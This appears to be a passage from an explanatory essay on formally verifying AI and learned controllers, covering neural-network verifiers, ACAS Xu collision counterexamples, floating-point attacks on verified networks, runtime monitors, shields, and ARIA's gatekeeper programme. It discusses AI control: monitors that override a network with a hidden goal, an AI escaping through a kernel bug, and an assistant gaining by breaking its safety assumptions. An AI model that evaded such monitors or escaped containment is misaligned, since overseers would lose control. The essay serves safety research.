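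A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because whoever writes it only has to recognise some safe actions, not anticipate every dangerous one. Even recognising safe actions may be hard in biology, given the gaps in knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds pointed out. A board would probably have to rely on experience with particular sequences instead of a general theory of which ones are harmless.

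Such a list also limits what the machine can do. A DNA synthesiser that has to wait for the board to approve each new sequence, even a harmless one, could still be useful, but a chatbot restricted to approved sentences would lose most of its value.

The 2021 essay asks advocates to describe dangers whose outcome depends on whether a program met a particular specification. Some arise in cybersecurity. If an AI could escape from its computer only through a bug in the operating-system kernel, a kernel with a proof like seL4's might stop it. The essay describes verification as less relevant to harm that builds up from the ordinary behaviour of many systems. For example, a company's AI assistants might gradually leave people less able to supervise them without breaking any written rule.

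One commenter on the essay, a researcher who works on testing tools, argued that safety properties are worth writing in code even if nobody can prove them. Writing them makes people clarify what they mean, and a computer can search for cases that violate them. A developer could start with a rule that an AI agent never deletes a backup without a person's approval. The rule covers only a tiny part of "cause no serious harm", but it is precise enough to test, and the first violation would show the developer something specific to fix.

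## Can systems with learned components be verified?

Every line of the maximum program has a purpose that someone can state, and the loop invariant describes what the lines achieve together. A neural network, by contrast, is a long series of multiplications and additions whose numbers, called parameters, come from training on examples, and nobody can say what most of them are for. To get a guarantee about a system that contains a network, engineers can either treat the network as one large formula and prove something about its outputs, or leave it unproved and verify a simple component that overrides the network when danger is near.

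### Bounding what a network can output

Most of the networks in this research are built from ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each neuron applies ReLU to a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. A typical property to prove is that every input in some range produces an output within some other range.

The basic technique, *bound propagation*, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has two identical neurons and outputs y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, each neuron's value also lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that tracks only these ranges has to allow for the first neuron being 1 while the second is 0, or the reverse, so it computes a range of −1 to 1 for *y*.

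Splitting the input range gives tighter bounds. If *x* lies between 0 and 0.5, the same reasoning puts *y* between −0.5 and 0.5, and the upper half gives the same bounds. Proving that *y* stays within 0.01 of zero takes 100 pieces. Checking them takes little computation for one input, but a network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, has ten billion combinations.

A better verifier keeps track of how each value depends on the input. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is just *x*, so the verifier computes x − x = 0 and needs no splitting. The harder case is a range such as −1 to 1, where ReLU bends in the middle and no single formula fits. The verifier can then enclose it between two straight lines:

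x/2 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one shows that *y* is at most 1/2, and by symmetry at least −1/2. Plain ranges would have given bounds of −1 and 1. To tighten the bounds further, the verifier splits the range of *x* at 0, where the neurons bend. Both neurons give 0 when *x* is below 0 and *x* when it is above, so the output is exactly 0 in either case.

Each neuron that might be on either side of its bend can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verifiers rely on the bounds being tight enough to show that most neurons stay on one side, so that only a few need splitting. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so no known method avoids the bad cases altogether.

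### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system that is for unmanned aircraft and orders turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers had trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, using less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. Its inputs are the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives a score to each of five instructions: no action, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

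Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the precondition and leads to a forbidden output. It treats the number entering a neuron and the number leaving it as separate unknowns, initially allows them to violate the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after several repairs of the same neuron have failed. If it exhausts every case without finding a counterexample, the property holds. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons needed splitting.

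The researchers tested ten properties. One was that the network never advises "no action" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it was tried on, in about eight hours total. Another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. Reluplex also found an input for which one network's output contradicted the original table. This was a large advance over previous tools, which could handle networks with 10 to 20 neurons in a single hidden layer.

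But these properties concern a single decision, whereas a collision results from many decisions and from how the aircraft move between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over a whole encounter. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies in a straight line.

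The method rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the networks. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one instead of reasoning about their neurons. The analysis then works backwards from every way in which two aircraft can be within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. It calculates where they must have been one second earlier, keeps only the positions from which the networks would have given the instruction that leads to the near collision, and repeats this second by second. If a chain of these positions reaches back beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles, there is a complete flight from a safe start to a near collision. If every chain ends before reaching that range, the rounded system is safe.

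The proof failed within a minute. The method found flights that ended in near collisions, and they ended the same way when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the pilotless aircraft flies too slowly to get out of the way after the first instruction to turn. In a more disturbing one, the aircraft is already moving clear of the other's path when the networks command a turn that takes it back in.

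Simulation would probably have missed many of these cases. Developers had assessed the networks with 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions. When the two aircraft were also converging in altitude, the batches averaged 0.07 near collisions each, or about one in 21 million flights. The user's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second in these near collisions, but the backward search found one in which it flew at 964.

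Bak and Tran did prove the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which is over 680 miles per hour. A developer could install the rounding step along with the networks, so that the proof would cover the system that flies. The proof could still miss collisions, because the analysis checks for them only once a second, and two fast aircraft meeting head-on can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half that time. Bak and Tran suggest extending the method to continuous time. Their results show that a network can steer an aircraft into a collision even when its developers have proved every property of single decisions that they thought to check. The networks were an early prototype, so the results don't show that the current ACAS Xu is unsafe.

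### Proofs that rounding can break

Hatfield-Dodds complains that verifiers treat rounded numbers as exact. Rounding can make a result depend on the order of operations. A computer that stores numbers in the common 32-bit format and works out 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gets 0, because the format rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. A network performs millions of such operations, and different chips and software libraries perform them in different orders.

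Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks that classify small images. The networks were checked for *local robustness*, which means that no change to the image below a certain size alters the label. Jia and Rinard dimmed an image until the verifier only just certified it as robust. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random noise of about two ten-millionths to the pixels until the network gave a different label, which the verifier had certified could not happen. Each way of running the network produced different rounding errors, so each needed its own search.

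Such images lie at the edge of what the verifier accepts, and an ordinary user would almost never come across one. An adversary would look for them, though, and provably safe AI is supposed to withstand adversaries. Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies both the network and the image. They could then build networks that misled a second verifier, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to accept an untrusted network because it passed verification. One remedy is a safety margin, but it helps only if someone has proved that the rounding errors stay within it. The other remedies are to model the rounding exactly or to use networks that compute with whole numbers.

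### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition is the best measure of the field. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran 13 tools on thousands of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. The table gives the best tool's result on five sets of problems. "Refuted" means that the tool found a genuine counterexample.

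| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a small drone's controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Classifier for sentences | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the property on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but most people in 2017 would have been surprised to see image classifiers with millions of parameters in a verification competition. The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million. The researchers who proposed the two sets of image problems in the table also left out many of the easiest ones.

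How hard a network is to verify depends on its operations as well as its size. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The vision transformers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers had cut them down to two or three layers so that the tools might be able to verify them.

Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers that he had trained this way. One of them labelled 57 per cent of its test images correctly, and a leading verifier could prove robustness for 35 per cent against changes of up to 8/255 of a pixel's brightness range. Ordinary networks label well over 90 per cent of such images correctly, but without any proof of robustness.

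On the main set of problems, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the winner did so once. One newcomer made most of these errors because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. A more basic weakness is that when a tool reports that a property holds, it generally gives no proof that a small separate program could check. Users therefore have to trust the whole verifier, including its graphics code and arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

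This matters more now that AI writes verifiers too. Two developers created Vibecheck, the close runner-up, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It returned no incorrect results on the main problems, but nobody has proved that it is correct. An untrusted author is a much bigger problem for a tool that only reports results than for one that has to produce a proof.

The sentence classifiers are the closest the competition comes to chatbots. One recognises when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point, and the classifier sorts these points. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked whether the classifier sorts every point in the box the same way. A proof covers infinitely many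 points, but it doesn't guarantee that the next user's wording falls inside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier, not the language model that supplies the numbers.

Researchers have begun trying to verify actual language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method for checking that tiny changes to the input of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, leave its next word unchanged. For one size of change, the method approved 20 of 50 samples. But it relies on a safety factor that the researchers chose by experiment. They doubled their estimate of the error because a smaller factor had let wrong approvals through. The doubled factor produced no wrong approvals in 450 tests, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that it never will.

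Companies rarely publish the size of their most capable models, but some openly available models have about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 8,000 times as many as GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and 77 million times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Hatfield-Dodds was right that verification tools are far from handling such models. Progress since 2017 has been fast, but mostly on other kinds of networks.

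### Controllers with proved stability

A network with a few hundred parameters can be enough to balance a drone or hold a valve in position, because these tasks involve only a few measurements and outputs. Engineers want such a system to be *stable*, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance and stays there.

The usual proof relies on a *Lyapunov function*, which works like the energy of the mass on a spring with friction. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and always falling. The system must therefore end up at the target, and the proof doesn't require simulating its path.

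Suppose *x* measures how far a machine has drifted from its target, and x′ = x + u, where *u* is the controller's push. Without the controller, the drift grows. A network with two neurons can compute u = 2·ReLU(−x) − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −2x. Then x′ = −x, and the drift shrinks toward zero. The Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate 2x·x′ = −2x², which is negative except at the target, so the controlled system is stable from any starting point.

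Now suppose the motor can't push harder than 1. Once the drift exceeds 1/2, the push stays at its limit and *V* changes at the rate 2x² − 2|x|, which is negative only while |x| is below 1. A machine that starts at 0.9 therefore recovers, but one that starts at 1.1 drifts away for good. The starting points from which a system returns to its target make up its *region of attraction* (*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, 2025). A proof of stability is of little use unless it identifies this region.

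For real machines, researchers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function. Training only makes the function fall at the sampled points, and as *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) stresses, someone must then verify that it falls everywhere between them. Verification is particularly difficult near the target, where the function hardly changes, and earlier approximate methods could not certify that the system settles.

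*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The system has three state variables. A solver confirmed that the Lyapunov conditions hold throughout a specified region, and in simulation the ball settled at the intended height. The drone controller in the competition has six inputs, but a small network trained to imitate the physics models the drone's motion. The proof is about this model, so its value depends on how closely the model matches a real drone.

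These guarantees may be all an engineer needs for a small controller, but they don't get us much closer to verifying alignment. Local robustness means that an answer doesn't change when the input changes slightly, but the answer can still be wrong. A network that labels every photograph "cat" is perfectly robust. Stability means that a system reaches a target someone has already specified. Neither property describes a network's goals, and no known range of outputs corresponds to good intentions. Even if verifiers could handle a trillion parameters, their users would still have to decide what property to check, the same difficulty as with "cause no serious harm."

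### Guarding a network instead of proving it

The other route works for a network of any size, because only a simple backup controller and the switch to it need proofs. Ammann's arrangement, in which a simple controller takes over from an advanced one, is an example of this *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. (The name is unrelated to the simplex method that Reluplex extends.) Most of the work is calculating how late the switch can safely act. The Boeing 777 uses a similar idea, backing up an elaborate flight controller with a simpler one derived from the older 747.

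The stopping car example shows why such a proof can cover a neural network. The theorem holds for every choice the computer is permitted to make, so it still holds if a network with a trillion parameters makes the choices, as long as a runtime monitor blocks acceleration when the distance to the obstacle is less than *S*.

At 20 m/s, with the earlier figures, *S* is 42.8 metres. The monitor allows a command from the network to accelerate with 50 metres left, but if the network repeats the command with 42 metres left, the monitor brakes instead and the car stops about 2 metres short. The monitor needs only the distance, the speed and one line of arithmetic, so it works the same way whether the command results from poor training, a hacker or a hidden goal.

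ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such monitors from a model already verified in KeYmaera X. An engineer who wrote the monitor by hand might get a sign wrong or forget a condition. The monitor has to check whether the model could have produced the change between the state before a control cycle and the state after it. A prover reduces this check to an arithmetic test and proves that the model could have produced any change that passes.

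The method yields two kinds of test. One checks the controller's decision before it takes effect, as in the car example. The other checks whether the resulting motion matches the model. If the car has acceleration *a*, then after *t* seconds its speed should be v + a·t, and the distance should have shrunk by v·t + a·t²/2. Sensors are never exact, so in practice this test has to accept a range of values.

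The second test would detect the wet road on which the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, because after a tenth of a second of braking the car would have lost 0.4 m/s of speed instead of 0.5. But a car that began braking 42.8 metres from the obstacle would by then be about 41 metres away and need 48 metres to stop, so the alarm would come too late to prevent a collision. A monitor that checks the model can limit the damage from a wrong assumption only if the design includes a safety margin.

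Even if a monitor's design is correct, errors can enter when someone programs it with rounded numbers and compiles it. VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues presented in 2018, guards against these errors with a chain of proofs. It uses ModelPlex to derive monitors from a verified model, then replaces each exact number with a lower and an upper limit that the computer can store. If the distance is somewhere between 42.7 and 42.9 metres and the threshold is 42.8, the test might fail, so the monitor brakes. A verified compiler then produces the machine code. Rounding of the kind that Jia and Rinard exploited can make such a monitor too cautious, but it can't make it unsafe. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a small wheeled robot, which is a much simpler case than a car in traffic.

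*Shielding* applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Such a program has to try bad actions to learn that they are bad, which is a problem if it controls a real machine. A shield removes unacceptable actions from its options, both during and after training.

For example, a robot might use one unit of charge per step and be required never to run out of charge away from its charger. A computer can find the safe states by working backwards from the unsafe ones, much as Bak and Tran did. It first marks as lost every state in which the robot has no charge and is not at the charger. It then marks every state from which all moves lead to lost states, and repeats this until it finds no more. The robot is safe in the remaining states, where its charge is at least its distance from the charger in steps. With 10 units of charge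 and a distance of 8, it may take another step away, which leaves 9 units for 9 steps. With 10 units and a distance of 9, the shield forbids that step. The robot can learn any behavior within these limits.

The amount of computation needed to build a shield depends on the number of states in the model, not on the size of the network. That number can grow very quickly, and a warehouse with twenty robots has vastly more states than one with a single robot. A program that has always trained behind a shield may also never learn to avoid the danger itself, so it may behave worse without one.

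### What the guard needs

The US Air Force has used a guard of this type on F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of time to pull up, the system rolls the aircraft upright, climbs and hands back control. It has been credited with saving more than ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. It overrides human pilots rather than neural networks, and its developers relied mainly on simulation and flight tests, not on machine-checked proof. But the design would be much the same if a network were flying the aircraft, and it is good evidence that a fairly simple override can prevent disasters without modeling how the pilot or network makes decisions.

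The F-16 system works because pulling up is nearly always a safe response to approaching ground. Similarly, the car can brake and the robot can return to its charger. ACAS Xu has a harder task because no single manoeuvre is safe in every encounter, but a monitor could have prevented the turn back into the other aircraft's path by checking whether flying straight was safer. The protection a monitor gives is limited by how safe its fallback is, and the monitor has to switch to the fallback while it can still work.

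The guard also needs a model that reveals the danger in time. For the F-16, this means a prediction of the aircraft's path over the next few seconds and a map that shows every mountain. The guard won't react to a tower that isn't on the map. If the model is cautious, the guard will interrupt when nothing is wrong, and people may switch it off. Omohundro's gatekeeper for advanced AI has the same architecture, so it would also need an equivalent of the distance *S*, a quantity that it can calculate before the harm occurs and that reliably separates safe actions from dangerous ones. A list of permitted sequences might serve for a DNA synthesiser, but nobody has proposed an equivalent of *S* for a chatbot's advice.

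For systems that use learning, the hardest requirement to meet is that the sensors be accurate, because the distance to the obstacle may come from a neural network that interprets camera images. If that network misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives a large value of *d* and lets the car accelerate. The car then hits the pedestrian even though the theorem is still true. A second monitor could correct this error only if it had another way to detect what is in the road.

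Engineers can add a sensor that measures distance directly, such as radar, and have the monitor use the smaller of the two distance readings. This works well for a wall or a stopped lorry, but less well when safety depends on recognising something, such as a child at the kerb who is about to run after a ball. The car still needs the learned component for that, and the only proofs available are the kind that verifiers can give about image classifiers, which show that the label won't change if the pixels change very slightly.

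## How far is it from closed systems to the open world?

Even a camera that recognised every child could not tell whether the child at the kerb is about to run. Engineers therefore have to put an assumption about the child's behaviour into the world model, and the guarantee holds only if that assumption is true. The maximum program needs no such assumption. One can judge the distance between the two by listing what engineers must add to the world model and the specification as a system moves further into the open world. For each addition, it matters whether anyone can test it and whether anyone would gain by making it false.

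### From a list of numbers to a crowd of people

| System | What the guarantee assumes | Can anyone test this? | Who gains by breaking it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that finds a maximum | the list isn't empty | yes, with one line of code before each call | hardly anyone |
| Operating-system kernel | the processor, caches and attached devices behave as modelled | mostly, but nobody can test for leaks they haven't thought of | anyone who wants the data on the machine |
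| Train on its own track | the brakes are strong enough, the sensors are right and nothing else uses the track | yes, by measurement and inspection | a saboteur |
| Two aircraft meeting | the pilot obeys in time and the other aircraft flies roughly as predicted | partly, from flight records and simulators | only someone who wants a collision |
| Car in traffic | other drivers brake and steer within set limits | yes, but drivers' habits can change | drivers in a hurry, people staging a crash |
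| Power grid | forecasts of demand and weather are good enough, and outsiders can't reach the controls | for common conditions, but hardly for rare combinations | attackers, traders who profit from a shortage |
| General assistant | people react to its answers in expected ways, and the definition of harm is right | only for narrow questions | users who want forbidden help, possibly the assistant itself |

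The order doesn't follow the amount of physics in the model. A train's model contains much more physics than a kernel's, but its assumptions are in one respect safer. Brakes wear out at a rate that engineers can measure and allow for. Past failure rates can't support a guarantee about a kernel in the same way, because anyone who knows how to use Spectre can choose when to make the processor violate the proof's assumptions.

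The specification also changes from system to system. The seL4 specification has thousands of lines, while the main requirement for a train or an aircraft fits in a sentence, because a collision is easy to define. The requirement is harder to write for cars and more open systems. A car on a public road can't avoid every possible collision, so somebody has to decide which ones it must prevent.

### Keeping a safe distance from another driver

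In the earlier stopping example, the car approached a stationary obstacle. In traffic the obstacle is usually another car, and the distance available for stopping depends on how hard its driver brakes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) works out what a self-driving car can still guarantee. All three were at Mobileye, which develops driving technology.

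"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" concedes that no car can be sure of never being in a collision. If a car has others in front, behind and on both sides, nothing it does can stop one of them from hitting it, and it could avoid every such situation only by staying in the car park. The paper's goal is therefore a car that never *causes* a collision. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives a precise mathematical definition of the legal duty to take reasonable care. The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

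For two cars in the same lane, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + ρa)²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

or zero if this is negative. Here *v* is the rear car's speed and *u* the front car's. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, and may still be accelerating at a rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The first three terms are the distance *S* from the stopping example, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

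Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and c = 8 m/s². The rear car needs up to 139.4 metres to stop and the front car needs 56.25 metres, so the minimum gap is 83.2 metres.

The proof must show that the cars never touch on the way to a standstill. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it remains faster until both have stopped, because it brakes less sharply. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula ensures that it isn't negative at the end. An induction like the one for a loop invariant extends this to a whole journey. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. With several cars nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each and obeys the strictest, so its computer never has to consider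 all the cars' possible movements together.

Suppose the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops in 45 metres, which makes the gap 11.3 metres too short if the rear car was accelerating during its half-second response time, as the rules permit. The rear car then hits the stationary car at about 9.5 m/s. If the rear car was holding its speed instead, it stops less than a metre behind the front car.

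The wet road in the stopping example also broke an assumption about braking, but that assumption concerned the car's own tyres and the road, which its owner could measure. Here, *c* describes what another driver will do in a car whose brakes nobody in the rear car has inspected. Choosing a very large *c* means assuming that every car in front could stop dead, and the gap would then be 139.4 metres. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane at this speed would carry about 750 cars an hour instead of 1,220.

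Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, because the values determine what one driver may reasonably expect of another. This seems sensible, but it partly replaces a prediction with a rule about blame. If the regulator sets *c* at 8 and the driver in front brakes at 10, the rear car can follow the rules and its passengers can still get hurt.

Drivers may also have reasons to behave differently from the drivers engineers studied. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. A driver in a hurry can cut into an 83-metre gap, knowing that the car behind will brake. Someone staging a crash for insurance money can brake as hard as their car allows. The more reliably a self-driving car follows its rules, the easier it is to exploit, so data collected before such cars were common may not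 describe the traffic they will drive in.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that if developers relied on test drives instead, showing a rate of one fatality per billion hours would take roughly thirty billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. RSS at least gives people something specific to check. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes it as a way to break safety down into concrete conditions rather than a method of driving, and treats a complete safety proof for automated driving as a future goal. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the rules as a case study in formal verification, and removes the shape of the road from the model by giving each car a position along and across its lane.

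### A grid, and an assistant that talks to people

A power grid depends on people, like the car, and is exposed to attackers, like the kernel. Demand depends on what millions of households do, and the model of the network goes out of date whenever somebody fits solar panels to a roof. Events outside the energy system, such as a lockdown during an epidemic, also change when people use electricity.

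Adding spare equipment helps, but the calculation usually assumes that failures are independent. On that assumption, two lines that are each out of service for one hour in a thousand will both be out for only one hour in a million. A storm that brings down both lines breaks the assumption, but engineers can estimate from weather records how often that happens. An attacker who controls both switches can also cut both lines at once, and will probably choose the coldest evening of the year. Such attacks have become easier because the connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic now often use the internet instead of dedicated wires, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

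For systems that deal with people, Dalrymple and colleagues in effect suggest a sound overapproximation of human behaviour, in which the proof has to cover a set of things a person might do. This works if the set is small. The model of the aircraft encounter, for example, allows for the pilot climbing harder than instructed.

On a street, the set of possible movements a proof must cover is already too large. A child who is standing one metre from a car's path and can run at 3 m/s could reach it in a third of a second. If the car takes half a second to respond, no one can prove that it will avoid the child, whatever the car's speed, so a car that needed such a proof could never pass a child on the pavement. Drivers pass children every day because they assume that most children will stay where they are.

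An assistant that answers questions is harder to prove safe. If its world model lets readers do anything with an answer, hardly any useful answer is provably safe. Restricting the model to sensible readers would make proofs possible, but it would exclude many of the people most likely to cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the assistant never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. This would make the world model much less important, but it would require a reliable way to read an AI system's beliefs, which nobody has for today's systems.

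### ARIA's attempt to reach the grid

The British research agency ARIA set out to demonstrate guarantees for physical systems in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Its first director was David Dalrymple, one of the two lead authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, describes a "gatekeeper" that uses powerful AI models for three jobs:

- They help experts write the world model and the safety specification, and people audit every change.
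- They search for proofs, which a verified checker accepts or rejects.
- They serve as raw material for a smaller or simpler network, which a training process shapes until someone can verify it.

Only the last network runs the grid or the supply chain, and only after the checker has accepted a proof that

for every condition C in I, Pr(the system becomes unsafe | C) ≤ p.

*I* is the set of starting conditions that the experts consider plausible. The phrase "for every" makes this stronger than the result of an ordinary test. Suppose a controller always fails in one condition out of a thousand and never in the others. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, which would pass a limit of 1 per cent. But it fails the gatekeeper's test, because the probability of failure in that one condition is 100 per cent.

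Dalrymple also proposes a way to avoid blaming an AI controller for some of the harm that would have happened anyway. His example specification compares the controller with a system that does nothing. The probability that someone comes to harm under the controller who would otherwise have been unharmed must be below one in 10,000. But this rule can forbid sensible choices. Suppose a fault is about to black out a city, and the controller can prevent the blackout by cutting off a village. Someone in the village may come to harm who would have been safe if the controller had done nothing, and the specification gives no credit for the people saved in the city.

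The programme would try this only in selected fields. Dalrymple wanted them to be well understood and predictable, like those Ammann favours, and to let people measure what matters. Besides grids and supply chains, his candidates included designing clinical trials and allocating capacity in mobile networks. These criteria exclude many of the cases in Dickson's argument about physics and biology, but they do not answer the argument. Many applications would still qualify. Dalrymple wrote that developers might agree to use powerful AI only in this way if it brought more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's potential value and made unrestricted use safe within 15 years. The 5 per cent comes from a simplified model of how the developers would bargain, so it is a condition for success, not an estimate of what gatekeepers can deliver.

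ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list includes 22 theory projects to define a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. Nine teams received funding in April 2025 to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that was to spend £18 million on machine learning, including the proof-searching models. Dalrymple explained that AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected, so most of these abilities would soon exist anyway. ARIA later dropped its planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. It said this was because events had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The hypothesis mattered because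 a gatekeeper reduces the risk from a powerful model only if people can't easily use the same model without one.

In May 2026 Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, set out the revised plan in a new version of *Safeguarded AI*. She judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and aimed instead to make society more resilient by verifying software and infrastructure. She still lists grids, transport and medical devices for later, but the programme ends in 2027.

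One of Dalrymple's ideas for the new phase was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that control critical infrastructure. This would help protect a power grid without any model of demand or weather, because the proof would only be about messages. In this way, verified software can be useful in the open world even though its guarantee covers only what happens inside a computer.

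By early December 2026, ARIA had announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The physical application the page describes in most detail is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes, and is working with companies on applications. The page mentions no physical system run by a controller with a proved limit on the probability of harm.

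ARIA changed direction before anyone had made a full attempt at such a controller, so the change is only weak evidence about whether one is possible. But Dalrymple said he preferred information technology partly because people learn much faster there whether something works. If that is right, guarantees for grids will arrive later than guarantees for software, even if they are possible in principle. ARIA also points out that defenders have to secure every entry point while an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses, which made the software problem more urgent.

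### When nobody knows which model is right

The gatekeeper's guarantee covers many starting conditions but still relies on a model of what happens next. Often there are several plausible models, and they disagree. Suppose three theories make these predictions about one action:

| Theory | How plausible it is | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 90% |

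The plausibility-weighted average is about 1.2 per cent. If the limit is 5 per cent, a guard that uses the average will allow the action, which is disastrous if C is true. A guard that always uses the worst prediction will block it, but then anyone could block any action by inventing a pessimistic enough theory.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a rule between these extremes. The guard ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined plausibility of itself and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk predicted by any theory it has kept. With α = 0.1 it keeps only A, and the predicted risk is 0.1 per cent. With α = 0.05 it keeps A and B, and the risk is 2 per cent. With α = 0.005 it keeps all three, and the risk is 90 per cent.

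The guarantee holds only if the true theory is one of the candidates. Let *p* be the true theory's plausibility before any evidence comes in. If α is less than δ*p*, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guard never underestimates the true risk, however long it runs.

The proof tracks how evidence changes the true theory's plausibility. Take a fair coin and a rival theory that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time, with each theory starting at 1/2. The true theory's plausibility falls to 5/13 after heads and rises to 5/7 after tails. The reciprocals of these are 2.6 and 1.4, which average 2, the reciprocal of the starting plausibility. Bengio and colleagues use the general fact that the reciprocal doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1 per cent. There is therefore at least a 99 per cent chance that the true theory always keeps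 more than a hundredth of its starting plausibility, and a small enough α then keeps it in the set.

The drawback is that a large set of theories requires a tiny α. If a million theories start out equally plausible, then *p* is one in a million, and 99 per cent confidence requires α to be below one in a hundred million. The guard must then consider theories that the evidence has made very unlikely, and one of those will probably predict that any useful action leads to disaster.

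Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in an experiment with a simulated gambling machine that has ten levers and explodes if it pays out too much. A player pulls up to 25 levers and has to learn which of 1,024 theories describes the payouts. With a very small α, the guard blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that averaged the theories, so it showed no clear practical advantage even under ideal conditions, with the true theory always among the candidates.

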